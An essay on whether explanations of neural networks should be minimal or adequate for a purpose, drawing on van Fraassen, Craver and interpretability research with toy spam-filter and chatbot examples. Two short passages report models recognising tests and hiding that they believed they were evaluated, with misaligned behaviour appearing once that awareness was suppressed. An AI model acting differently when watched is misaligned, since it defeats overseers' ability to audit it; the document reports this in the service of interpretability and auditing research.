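# Must a good explanation of a neural network be minimal, or only adequate for a purpose?

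## What it means to explain a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. A training procedure sets the numbers used in those multiplications, called weights, by adjusting them little by little until the outputs are good enough, so no programmer chooses them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the parts inside a trained network produce its behaviour. People in the field often look for the smallest set of parts that produces a behaviour, and offer that set as the explanation. Many philosophers of science would instead require an explanation to answer the question somebody asked, in as much detail as that question needs.

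A neural network is hard to explain even when all the data about it is available. Anyone who has the weights can recompute every step for any input, stop the calculation halfway, change a value and let it continue. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a biologist knowing every reaction in every cell of a body. Yet the weights alone are almost no help to someone who wants to know why a model refused a request, or whether it would refuse the same request in French. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is stored in millions of weights. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the reader can see every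 machine instruction but still has to work out what the program does.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its activity.

A hypothetical spam filter has two inputs, L and U, and three neurons. L is 1 if a message contains a link and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the sender is unknown and 0 otherwise. Neuron A computes 2L, neuron B computes L + U, and neuron C computes U − L, or zero if that is negative. The score is A + B − C, and the filter flags any message that scores above 1.5.

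| Message | A | B | C | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link, known sender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| No link, unknown sender | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Link, known sender | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes |
| Link, unknown sender | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | yes |

The table shows that the filter's decision depends only on the link. The sender changes the score (3 against 4) but never the decision, which is easy to miss in the formulas because U enters two of the three neurons. The filter has only four possible inputs, so they all fit in a table. A large language model has billions of weights and too many possible inputs to list, so researchers have to experiment on its parts instead.

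A component is any part of a network that researchers can study separately, such as a neuron, a connection, or an attention head, which moves information from one word's position to another's in a language model. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that a researcher claims produces a particular behaviour.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a component. Many stopped treating single neurons as components because the neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things (the best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars), and trained second models to separate the mixtures. Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread the early evidence and that most neurons in modern models have one main function. The number of components in a "smallest" circuit depends on what researchers count as a component.

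### Switching parts off and swapping their values

Ablation means switching a component off to see what changes. If we set neuron A to zero on a message with a link from a known sender, the score falls from 3 to 1 and the filter no longer flags the message. This shows that A's activity was a cause of the flag.

The result depends on how a component is turned off. Researchers sometimes set its activity to its average instead of zero. Neuron A's average over the four messages is 1, and at that value the same message scores 2 and the filter still flags it.

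Redundancy causes more trouble. On a message with a link from an unknown sender, zeroing either A or B alone leaves a score of 2, so the filter still flags the message. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but zeroing both drops the score to 0. Large networks behave like this too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes ablations that leave behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways compensate, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

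Patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. The filter gives a score of 0 to a message that comes from a known sender and has no link. If we give neuron A the value 2 that it has when there is a link, the score rises to 2, so patching A alone is enough to make the filter flag the message. Patching only neuron B changes its value from 0 to 1 and raises the score to 1, which is too low for the filter to flag the message.

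A researcher can use these tools to propose a circuit and test it. If the researcher keeps neuron A and sets B and C to zero, the four scores become 0, 0, 2 and 2. Every decision matches the full network's, so the circuit consisting of A alone is faithful. A circuit is faithful if its predictions match what the network does, within a stated tolerance (here, the same decision) and over a stated scope (here, every possible input).

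*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports the same kind of test on a language model built as a testbed for this research. The behaviour was the probability that the model gives to the word "eat", and the proposed circuit had 11 neurons. The model kept 95% of the probability when every other neuron was set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were. So the 11 neurons are nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but the rest of the model can still partly produce it without them.

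### Nothing superfluous, or good enough for the purpose

One reason to want a minimal explanation is that a whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself, and nobody would call that an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the point formally: every network has a trivial causal model that meets the definition of a circuit, and adding a variable that contributes nothing to the output leaves it faithful. Requiring minimality rules out this padding. It also makes each omission a testable claim and keeps the explanation small enough for a person to hold in mind.

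The rival standard, adequacy for a purpose, requires only that an explanation be accurate and detailed enough to answer a stated question for a stated user. Its appeal is that users need different levels of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a very precise explanation, while someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may manage with a rougher one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without assuming that one of these levels is the real one. They see no reason to expect a single correct way to divide up a network.

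There is also a practical case for adequacy. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate was 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests. To weaken that recognition, researchers took the difference in internal activity between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activity. They then found misaligned behaviour at a rate of roughly 8%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team take this as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. They concede that in such work it is hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test and not from side effects of the intervention. A better explanation of the mechanism would help with this weakness.

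Adequacy is also easy to abuse. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that pragmatism without discipline can become "an excuse for vagueness", where researchers declare success on easy tasks and avoid asking whether their findings generalise. Adequacy is a meaningful standard only if the researcher names the purpose in advance and runs a test that the explanation could fail.

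Even the minimal standard depends on a purpose. The purpose determines what a circuit must reproduce and how closely, and nobody can look for the smallest circuit until that is settled. In the spam filter, neuron A is the smallest faithful circuit if the question concerns decisions. If the question concerns the score, and the circuit must match it to within 0.5 on every message, the smallest faithful circuit is the whole network. The remaining disagreement is over whether unnecessary parts make an explanation worse once the question is fixed.

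### Three meanings of "minimal"

Part of that disagreement comes from the word. A minimal explanation may be the one with the fewest components, the one with the shortest description, or one that contains no irrelevant detail. (Even "fewest components" has several grades, from circuits in which at least one part is indispensable to the smallest circuit that exists.)

In the spam filter example, an explanation can have the fewest possible components and still include irrelevant detail. Neuron A by itself is the smallest possible circuit. But a researcher who reports that A multiplies L by 2 has included an irrelevant detail, because with B and C switched off, any weight above 1.5 would produce the same decisions.

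A second invented network shows that the shortest description need not have the fewest components or be free of irrelevant detail. The network measures the brightness of a 100-pixel image by copying each pixel into its own neuron and adding up the 100 neurons. Suppose that pixels 12, 47 and 83 are dead and always read zero. The circuit with the fewest components then has 97 neurons, since the other three never change the total. The shortest description is "add up all the pixels", which includes the three neurons that make no difference for any image in scope. To describe the smaller circuit, a researcher would have to write that same sentence and then list the exceptions.

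Brevity also does not guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that compressing a file into a zip archive makes it shorter but not obviously easier to understand.

### How hard a search can be

The obvious way to find the circuit with the fewest components is to try every subset of neurons. Each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets, so 3 neurons have 8, 30 have about a billion, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

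Computer scientists call a problem fast to solve if some method avoids this doubling and the work grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. With such a method, twice as many neurons might take four or eight times the work. Sorting a list is fast in this sense.

For a large family of search problems, such as timetabling and giant sudoku grids, a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in that family. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

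NP-hardness usually describes the worst case. It concerns methods that must solve every instance correctly, however rare the hard ones may be. Programs for NP-hard logic problems routinely solve industrial instances with millions of variables, because those instances have structure that the programs can exploit.

The smallest circuit is also easy to find in some cases. Suppose each neuron adds its own positive amount to a score, and the circuit has to keep the score above a threshold on one input. The researcher can then find a smallest circuit by ranking the neurons by contribution and taking them from the top until the total passes the threshold. This ranking becomes unreliable when neurons cancel each other out or matter only in combination. We can't tell from a proof that the general problem is NP-hard whether training tends to produce networks where the ranking works or networks where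 it fails.

Such proofs already affect how researchers work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* drops the requirement that a circuit be minimal, citing a result by Adolfi and colleagues that finding minimal circuits is intractable.

### What the choice decides in safety work

The standard researchers choose affects what they look for. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a recent split in the field between an "ambitious" camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a "pragmatic" one, which wants targeted interventions for particular cases. Interpretability teams at two leading companies have moved towards the pragmatic side. Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal in 2025. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact,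 but Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that over the previous year the team had shifted towards safety work likely to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at several levels of abstraction.

Whether an explanation must be minimal or only adequate also determines what an auditor may accept as evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in plain English, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The descriptions do not identify circuits, and the training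 does not directly reward them for being true, so the team checked its findings with independent methods. An auditor who required minimal circuits would have to disregard this evidence. One who required only adequacy could use it to find problems, where a few misses are tolerable, but not to prove that a model has none.

A minimal circuit can also be the wrong thing to look for. Suppose an engineer wants to stop the invented spam filter from flagging messages and switches off neuron A, the smallest circuit that reproduces its decisions. Messages with a link from an unknown sender still score 2 through neuron B, so the filter still flags them. To disable a behaviour, the engineer needs to know every route that produces it, and the smallest sufficient circuit may contain only one.

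*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, finds this problem in real models. An analysis can identify a genuine causal pathway without showing whether that pathway is enough to produce the behaviour or is one of several that produce it jointly. The review adds that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model generates a single token (a word or piece of a word), and that researchers still find it hard to isolate the computations behind behaviour that spans many tokens.

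## Stating the question the explanation must answer

People rarely state the full question they want an explanation to answer. "Why did the model refuse?" leaves open what the model might have done instead, what kind of reason the speaker wants, and whether the answer should also hold for other requests. Philosophers who defend pragmatic accounts of explanation, on which an explanation depends partly on who wants it and why, have worked out what the full question must include.

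### The parts of a why-question

The most detailed account is in van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980). Earlier philosophers had treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, and van Fraassen adds a third term, the context in which somebody asks. He borrows Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal car crash. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. All of them can be right, but their answers don't simply add up to one bigger answer, because each expert holds fixed what another varies. For example, the planner takes the bad brakes as given and claims that without the shrubbery the crash need not have happened, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and claims the same about the brakes.

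Van Fraassen represents a why-question as a triple, ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives, including P, of which only P is true. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of thing counts as a reason, such as an event that led up to the fact or a purpose the fact serves. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is true and bears the relation R to P and X.

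The same words can express different questions. If somebody asks why Adam ate the apple, "he was hungry" explains why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve, but not why he chose it over the other fruit in the garden. Questions about the same topic can also differ in their relevance relation, the kind of reason being requested. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want the cause, which is that the heart pumps it, or the function, which is to bring oxygen to the tissues.

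Sometimes changing the contrast leaves a question without an answer. Paresis is a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and few of them do. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, the answer can be that he had untreated syphilis. But if every member of his country club also has untreated syphilis, nobody can say why he alone among them has paresis. When a question's topic is false, or one of its supposed alternatives is also true, the right response is to correct the question.

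Van Fraassen grades an answer by how probable it is, by how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and by how it compares with other possible answers. An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. Suppose there are 1,000 possible outcomes. At first, outcome 1 and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, and the remaining 990 share the last 0.01. An answer then lowers outcome 1 to 0.09 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, which get about 0.0009 each. Outcome 1 is now about a hundred times as likely as any rival, so the answer helps explain why it happened and the others did not. The calculation has to leave out the knowledge that outcome 1 occurred, since otherwise its probability would already be 1. Van Fraassen admits that he can't say much about which background facts to keep, and adds that no other theory of explanation does better.

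One answer can also make another irrelevant. At one university, women had a lower admission rate than men, yet each department admitted both at about the same rate. The gap arose because women tended to apply to departments with higher rejection rates. If Janet applied in history and was rejected, "she applied in history" is a better answer to why than "she is a woman", because once we know her department, her sex makes no further difference to the probability of rejection. Philosophers say that the first fact screens off the second.

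### One refusal, three contrasts

Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer the message "How do I kill the process that is locking my database?" Component A adds 3 to a harm score when a message contains "kill", and component B subtracts 1 when a message is about computing, so this message scores 2. The chatbot answers messages that score below 1, asks what the user means when the score is at least 1 but below 2, and refuses at 2 or above. The previous version had the same two components but refused only at 3 or above and answered everything else.

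The user tries again with "stop" in place of "kill" and gets an answer. Why did the chatbot refuse the first message and answer the second? The reason is component A. Without "kill" the score is −1. A researcher could confirm A's role by patching its value from the second message into the first.

A product designer wonders why the chatbot refused instead of asking what the user meant. The word "kill" doesn't help much to explain this, because without it the chatbot would have answered, not asked a clarifying question. With the word held fixed, the chatbot refused because B subtracts too little. If B subtracted 1.5, the score would be 1.5 and the chatbot would ask. A colleague who writes the refusal policy might hold B fixed as well and blame the cutoff. Their questions have the same topic and contrast but different relevance relations, because the designer wants a fact about how the model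 processes messages and the colleague wants one about the rule it applies afterwards.

An engineer wants to know why the new version refuses a message that the old one answered. The refusal cutoff moved from 3 to 2. A and B are the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference. In a real model, the engineer would have to compare two sets of weights and the training data behind them.

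| Who asks | Refused, in contrast to what | Fact that answers | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Answering the "stop" message | A adds 3 for "kill" | Two messages |
| Designer | Asking what the user meant | B subtracts only 1 | Two strengths of B |
| Engineer | Answering, as the old version did | The cutoff fell from 3 to 2 | Two versions of the model |

The smallest circuit that reproduces the refusal on this message is A together with the cutoff. Switching off B raises the score to 3, and the chatbot still refuses. This circuit is enough for the user, but it leaves out B, which the designer needs to know about. It includes the cutoff, but the engineer couldn't learn from it that the cutoff used to be higher.

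Some questions about a refusal have no answer inside the network. If a separate filter blocked the message before it reached the model, the model never refused anything, and the user needs a correction. A chatbot may also refuse a message only once when a user sends it twice. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and that randomness may be the only difference between the two runs. Van Fraassen similarly says that we can explain why a uranium atom decayed, but not why it decayed at that particular time.

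### Who needs the answer, and how good it has to be

Van Fraassen's triple doesn't include what the listener can understand. Achinstein (1983), in *The Nature of Explanation*, starts from the act of explaining, in which a speaker intends to make something understandable to an audience. A doctor who says that John drank too much last night is explaining why John feels ill, but John's wife might use the same words to criticise him. Achinstein distinguishes correct explanations from good ones, because a correct explanation can be bad if the audience can't follow it or has no interest in it. He also denies that any single instruction, such as "cite a law" or "describe the microscopic parts", suits every scientific explanation. "Component A raised the harm score" is correct and may be good enough for an engineer, but not for the user, who has never heard of component A and wants to know which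 word to change.

The philosopher Parker makes a similar case about scientific models in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020). On her view, a model is adequate when it fits its target, user, method of use and circumstances, taken together. A climate model may be good enough to project the planet's average temperature but far too coarse to project rainfall in one valley. Even an accurate weather model is inadequate for forecasting tomorrow's weather if it takes a month to run.

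Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017). An idealisation is an assumption that scientists make although they know it is false, such as treating gas molecules as if they took up no space. Potochnik argues that idealisations contribute to understanding by helping to reveal a causal pattern, and that a single phenomenon belongs to many patterns, so researchers' interests determine which one to reveal. Circuit researchers also idealise when they set every component outside a circuit to zero, because this describes the network as if those components were inactive, which they are not in normal use. The resulting description can still answer the user's question about the chatbot, but it leaves out information needed to answer the designer's question.

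These accounts suggest a procedure for anyone about to explain a network's behaviour. The researcher should write down five things before the search begins:

1. The user. An engineer can change the weights, while a customer can only change the message.
2. The contrast. What else could the model have done, or which other input or model should the researcher compare it with?
3. The scope, which is the set of inputs that the answer has to cover.
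4. The tolerated error. How often may the explanation predict the wrong behaviour, and which mistakes matter most?
5. The action that depends on the answer. If nobody would do anything differently, it is hard to say how precise the answer should be.

The scope of the question needs the most care. A local claim covers one input or a listed few, and a researcher can check it completely. A claim about a distribution, such as all the messages that a help desk receives in a month, has to be tested on a random sample. If an explanation predicts the model's decision correctly on all of 1,000 sampled messages, the researcher can be 95% confident that it fails on no more than about 0.3% of the messages in the distribution. This bound does not apply to messages that an attacker crafts. A global claim covers every possible input, so one exception refutes it.

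People easily shift, without noticing, from explaining one decision to explaining the whole system. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, warns that a rule that helps explain one decision may not hold more generally, and may even contradict rules the system follows elsewhere.

Researchers can easily set the tolerated error badly when the behaviour is rare. If a model refuses 2% of messages, the claim that it never refuses is right for 98% of them but does not explain any of the refusals. Researchers should set separate limits for refusals that the explanation misses and refusals that it wrongly predicts.

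The designer's full question might be, "Why does the chatbot refuse messages about computing that contain violent words instead of asking what the user means?" The answer must hold for this month's help-desk messages and predict at least 95% of the refusals and 95% of the clarifying questions. It must also predict whether strengthening component B would turn refusals into clarifying questions. Testing that prediction requires strengthening B and observing what happens.

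A fully stated question can still have several answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They fixed the behaviour and the way of simplifying it, and still found incompatible explanations that passed the field's tests. One option they discuss is to accept this and require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it.

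### What stops anything from counting as relevant

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, make the best-known objection to van Fraassen, which is that nothing in his formal theory limits what may count as the relevance relation R. Suppose somebody asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day that year, and takes R to be astral influence. A true description of the positions of the planets could then count as an answer, provided that the date follows from some astrological theory. Without limits on R, almost any true statement can explain almost any fact, because a relation is formally only a set of pairs and somebody can always define one that links the two.

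Here is the same trouble in the chatbot. The message that it refused contains a double l, in "kill", and the message that it answered does not. So a double l separates the two cases perfectly, and a person who was free to choose any relevance relation could offer it as the explanation. (Causal models of networks run into a version of this problem when nothing limits how a researcher may match network states to the model's variables.)

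Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, defend van Fraassen, drawing on an earlier reply by Alan Richardson. They quote van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and context only narrows them down. Astrology is not accepted science, so a scientist should reject the question about Kennedy before anyone evaluates the answer.

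This deals with the astrologer, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* observes, the defence relies mostly on whatever science currently accepts. It offers little guidance when scientists disagree about whether a model explains something, even if they don't dispute that the model is true. Interpretability researchers are often in that position, because they have no settled theory of networks and don't agree on what counts as a component. Kitcher and Salmon also see a dilemma for van Fraassen, who holds that science aims only at theories that are right about what we can observe. They argue that if he restricts R enough to keep out nonsense, he has to admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations.

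Another reply restricts relevance to objective dependence. Salmon proposed using the philosopher Peter Railton's idea of an "ideal explanatory text", which would contain everything objectively relevant to a fact. Context would only determine which parts of the text to use. Lloyd and Anderson answer that scientists can read such a text only through their current theories, so adding it would not change which questions they accept or how they grade the answers.

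Researchers can apply the restriction more directly to neural networks. Even if they lack an accepted theory, they can change an input or a component, run the network again and see whether the behaviour depends on it. Woodward's theory of explanation, which is about what would happen under such interventions, is the usual version of this idea. To test the double l, a researcher can replace "kill" with "install". The double l is still there, but the score falls to −1 and the chatbot answers, so the double l was not relevant, whoever was asking.

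This also helps settle what role a questioner's interests may play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional theories can easily accept that interests determine what we want explained. They would face a problem only if interests also determined whether a given answer was explanatory once the question had been fully stated.

Van Fraassen's story of a tower and its shadow seems to support the stronger claim. Normally a tower's height explains the length of its shadow. In the story, a man killed the woman he loved and built a tower where he killed her, tall enough that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. Here the shadow seems to explain the height. Critics reply that his desire for the shadow explains the height, and that the desire came before the tower. If they are right, I think the story changes the cause but doesn't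 reverse cause and effect.

The chatbot fits the critics' view because A, B and the cutoff all make a difference to its behaviour whether or not anyone asks about them. The user's interests only determine which one to mention.

### Explanations that satisfy people and are false

Researchers in explainable AI design explanations of automated decisions, often for the people those decisions affect, and several philosophers have brought pragmatic accounts into the field. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Páez argues that the goal should be for the people involved to gain understanding. He thinks many machine learning models make it impossible to give a strictly true explanation, so he would relax that demand, and he recommends using simpler models that approximate the original. Nyrup and Robinson, writing about medical AI in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022),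 hold that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give them the information to draw the inferences they need for their purposes.

Zerilli defends explaining neural networks as people explain one another, in terms of beliefs and goals. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as a belief that the ban would protect local parks, not what happened in the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that if such reasons are good enough for judging a human official's decision, they should normally be good enough when a machine does the official's job. The explanation may be highly idealised and need not match the network's inner states, but it must predict the system's outputs, including on new inputs, much better than chance and at least as well as officials' stated reasons predict what officials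 do.

He illustrates this with a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose that it rates people over 21 as high risk if their offence is above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, and that it also counts many previous offences and bad behaviour against them. Anyone who knows these rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence at level 7 will get a low score. Real tools can be just as predictable. Zerilli cites a study by Dressel and Farid of a risk tool that several American states use. It takes in 137 variables, but two of them, age and number of previous convictions, were enough to predict its results.

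That finding supports Zerilli's claim that a short explanation can track a complicated system, but it doesn't show that the tool relies on those two variables. A rule can predict decisions using variables that only correlate with the real cause, in which case the explanation may satisfy its audience and still be false.

Suppose a bank's model rejects every loan applicant from one district and accepts everyone else. Low incomes are common in the district, where 95 of 100 applicants have them, compared with 5 of 100 elsewhere. The bank tells people that the model rejects applicants with low incomes. This explanation is short, sounds reasonable, and predicts 190 of the 200 decisions correctly. But income makes no difference once we know the district, just as Janet's sex made no difference once we knew her department.

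Whether the explanation passes Zerilli's test depends on the applicants in the sample. It predicts 95% of the decisions in this group, but it is wrong about every applicant whose income is not typical of where they live. It fails Nyrup and Robinson's definition for any applicant who wants to know how to get a loan, because it leads them to the wrong inference, even if they are satisfied with it. An applicant from the district who finds a better-paid job and reapplies will be rejected again. If the bank had written down what applicants were likely to do with the answer, it could have raised the income on a rejected application, kept the address the same, and seen that the decision didn't change.

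## Deciding which details to keep

Even when a question is fully stated, far more facts about the network are relevant than anyone would include in an answer. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about how to choose among such facts, mostly with biology and physics in mind. Circuit researchers make the same choice, and Williams and colleagues think they often make it without noticing. The search for the right way to divide up a network may rest on unexamined assumptions about what a good explanation is and which level of detail suits it, even though the task looks purely empirical.

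A hypothetical language model has to continue phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". When it reads the subject, 24 neurons respond, and none can have negative activity. An attention head, H, adds up their activity and moves the total to the position where the verb will go. The model writes "are" if the total is above 1 and "is" otherwise.

| Subject | Total moved by H | Verb |
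|---|---|---|
| key | 0.2 | is |
| dog | 0.4 | is |
| geese | 2.1 | are |
| keys | 2.4 | are |
| dogs | 2.7 | are |

For "keys", each of the 24 neurons contributes 0.1. Why does the model write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and not "is"?

### Parts and what they do

One influential view is that scientists explain something by describing the mechanism that produces it. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what those things do, such as binding or repelling. An explanation needs both. They write that what penicillin does cures pneumonia, not penicillin as such. A researcher who reports only that H and 24 neurons are "involved" in choosing the verb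 has named some entities but left out the activities: the neurons respond to plural subjects, H adds and moves, and a later part of the model compares the total with 1.

A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps between start and finish. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells build proteins. It showed where the energy came from and where the assembly happened, but it had no step that put the protein's building blocks, amino acids, in the right order. In 1954 James Watson filled this gap by proposing that RNA had holes of different shapes, each of which fitted a particular amino acid. He was wrong, because most of a cell's RNA turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA was very different, so its holes could hardly have produced their different proteins. An explanation of a neural network can also connect input to output without gaps and still be false,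 so researchers need experiments on the network's parts.

Every such description also has to stop at some level of detail. Machamer and colleagues say that it "bottoms out" in parts that a field accepts as unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions and don't go down to quantum physics. A different field, or the same field later, may stop at another level.

### Testing whether a part belongs

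An attention head gives each earlier word a score that determines how much information it takes from that word. A high score on "keys" might suggest that H helps to choose the verb. Millière and Buckner (2024) warn in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that these scores alone don't show how information flows through a model, and that researchers have to intervene on the model to find out.

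In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. It belongs if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does also changes the part. Critics objected to the second condition because what the whole does consists of what its parts do, so nobody can change the whole first and then see whether the parts respond.

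Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer by having the experimenter change the input to the mechanism instead. Their main example is a tiny roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. The revised test has three experiments, and a researcher could run them on H as follows:

1. Switch the part off. The researcher gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and sets H to 0. The model writes "is".
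2. Stimulate the part. The researcher gives the model "The key to the cabinet" and sets H to 2.4. The model writes "are".
3. Change the input and record the part. When the researcher changes "key" to "keys", H rises from 0.2 to 2.4 and the verb changes to "are".

Circuit researchers will recognise ablation in the first experiment and patching in the second. Craver and colleagues also require the activity in all three experiments to match in kind and size, a condition that is easier to forget. Touching the worm's head makes a certain neuron fire faster but cannot kill it, whereas extreme stimulation can. If the verb changed only when the researcher set H to 40, the researcher would learn little about what H does at 2.4.

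H passes, so it lies causally between the noun and the verb, which is how Craver and colleagues now define belonging to a mechanism. But if the researcher tests the 24 neurons one at a time on "keys", each one fails, because switching it off only lowers the total from 2.4 to 2.3. Craver and colleagues admit that their test misses redundant parts. If a person loses one kidney, the other can take over its work, yet both belong to the mechanism that regulates the blood. The test also misses parts that have to stay as they are. A bicycle won't go without its bottom bracket, which holds the axle that the pedals turn, but nobody can drive a bicycle by stimulating the bracket. Similarly, the cutoff of 1 is the same for every sentence, so the third experiment would never detect it.

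Passing the test is therefore enough to show that a part belongs, but failing it does not show that the part is irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, think this is too weak. Craver originally wanted explanations to describe "all and only" the relevant components, which requires some way to rule parts out. Suppose another head, G, becomes active whenever the subject is plural, but no later part of the model uses its output, so switching G off or stimulating it does not affect the verb. In 2007 Craver dismissed changes in the brain's blood flow on similar grounds, since they accompany thinking without being part of the mechanism. The revised test leaves G's status undecided. This matters to anyone who wants a minimal circuit, because proposing one means making a claim about every component outside it as well as those inside.

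Şerban (2026) argues in *Rethinking interlevel experiments* that the revision also reduces the relation between part and whole to ordinary causation, in which the input affects the output through the part. That is a loss for philosophers who thought mechanisms involved something more. It should matter less to circuit researchers, because they would run the same experiments on H under either description.

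### The dispute over more detail

The test shows that H belongs in the explanation but not how much detail about it to include. Much of the debate about detail began with a model that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. It describes mathematically how a nerve cell produces an electrical pulse as channels in its membrane open and close. The model did not specify what made the channels open and close, and Craver judged it a "mechanism sketch", short of a full explanation. Many philosophers took Craver's work, including his later work with David Kaplan, to mean that more detail always makes an explanation better.

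Craver rejects that reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have good practical reasons to omit details. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan reply that only relevant details count. They hold that a complete explanation of why one thing happened instead of another contains all and only the factors relevant to that contrast, which plays the same role as van Fraassen's contrast class. If the contrast is between "are" and "is", the total that H moves is relevant and G is not. If the researcher wants to explain the exact probability that a model gives to "are", the sixth decimal place of many weights becomes relevant too.

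It is hard to say where relevant detail ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a gas. Mechanists usually think that the motion of the gas's molecules explains its behaviour better than a law about pressure and temperature does. But they don't normally ask for the exact forces between the molecules, although these also make some difference to how the gas behaves. A rule for completeness would have to require describing the molecules' motion without also requiring the exact forces.

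Screening off may help, as it did with Janet's department and her sex. Once we know that the total is 2.4, each neuron's contribution makes no further difference to the verb. So a researcher explaining this contrast can report the total and leave out the 24 separate numbers.

Other mechanists defend explanations that leave details out. Levy and Bechtel, in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), argue that the pattern of connections in a mechanism can explain its behaviour whatever the parts are made of. They discuss small wiring patterns that recur in the networks by which genes switch one another on. In one well-known pattern, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and Y. If X comes on only briefly, Y has no time to build up, so Z stays off. One can work this out from the wiring without knowing any chemistry.

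Levy has also complained that the word "sketch" leaves no room for models that are sketchy on purpose. Machamer and colleagues have a term that comes close, "schema", for a description that leaves out parts scientists know and could put back. They call a description a sketch if it has gaps that nobody can fill yet. "H adds up the neurons' activity" is a schema for a researcher who has measured the neurons but a sketch for one who has only guessed that such a head exists, so coarseness alone does not show which of the two a researcher has.

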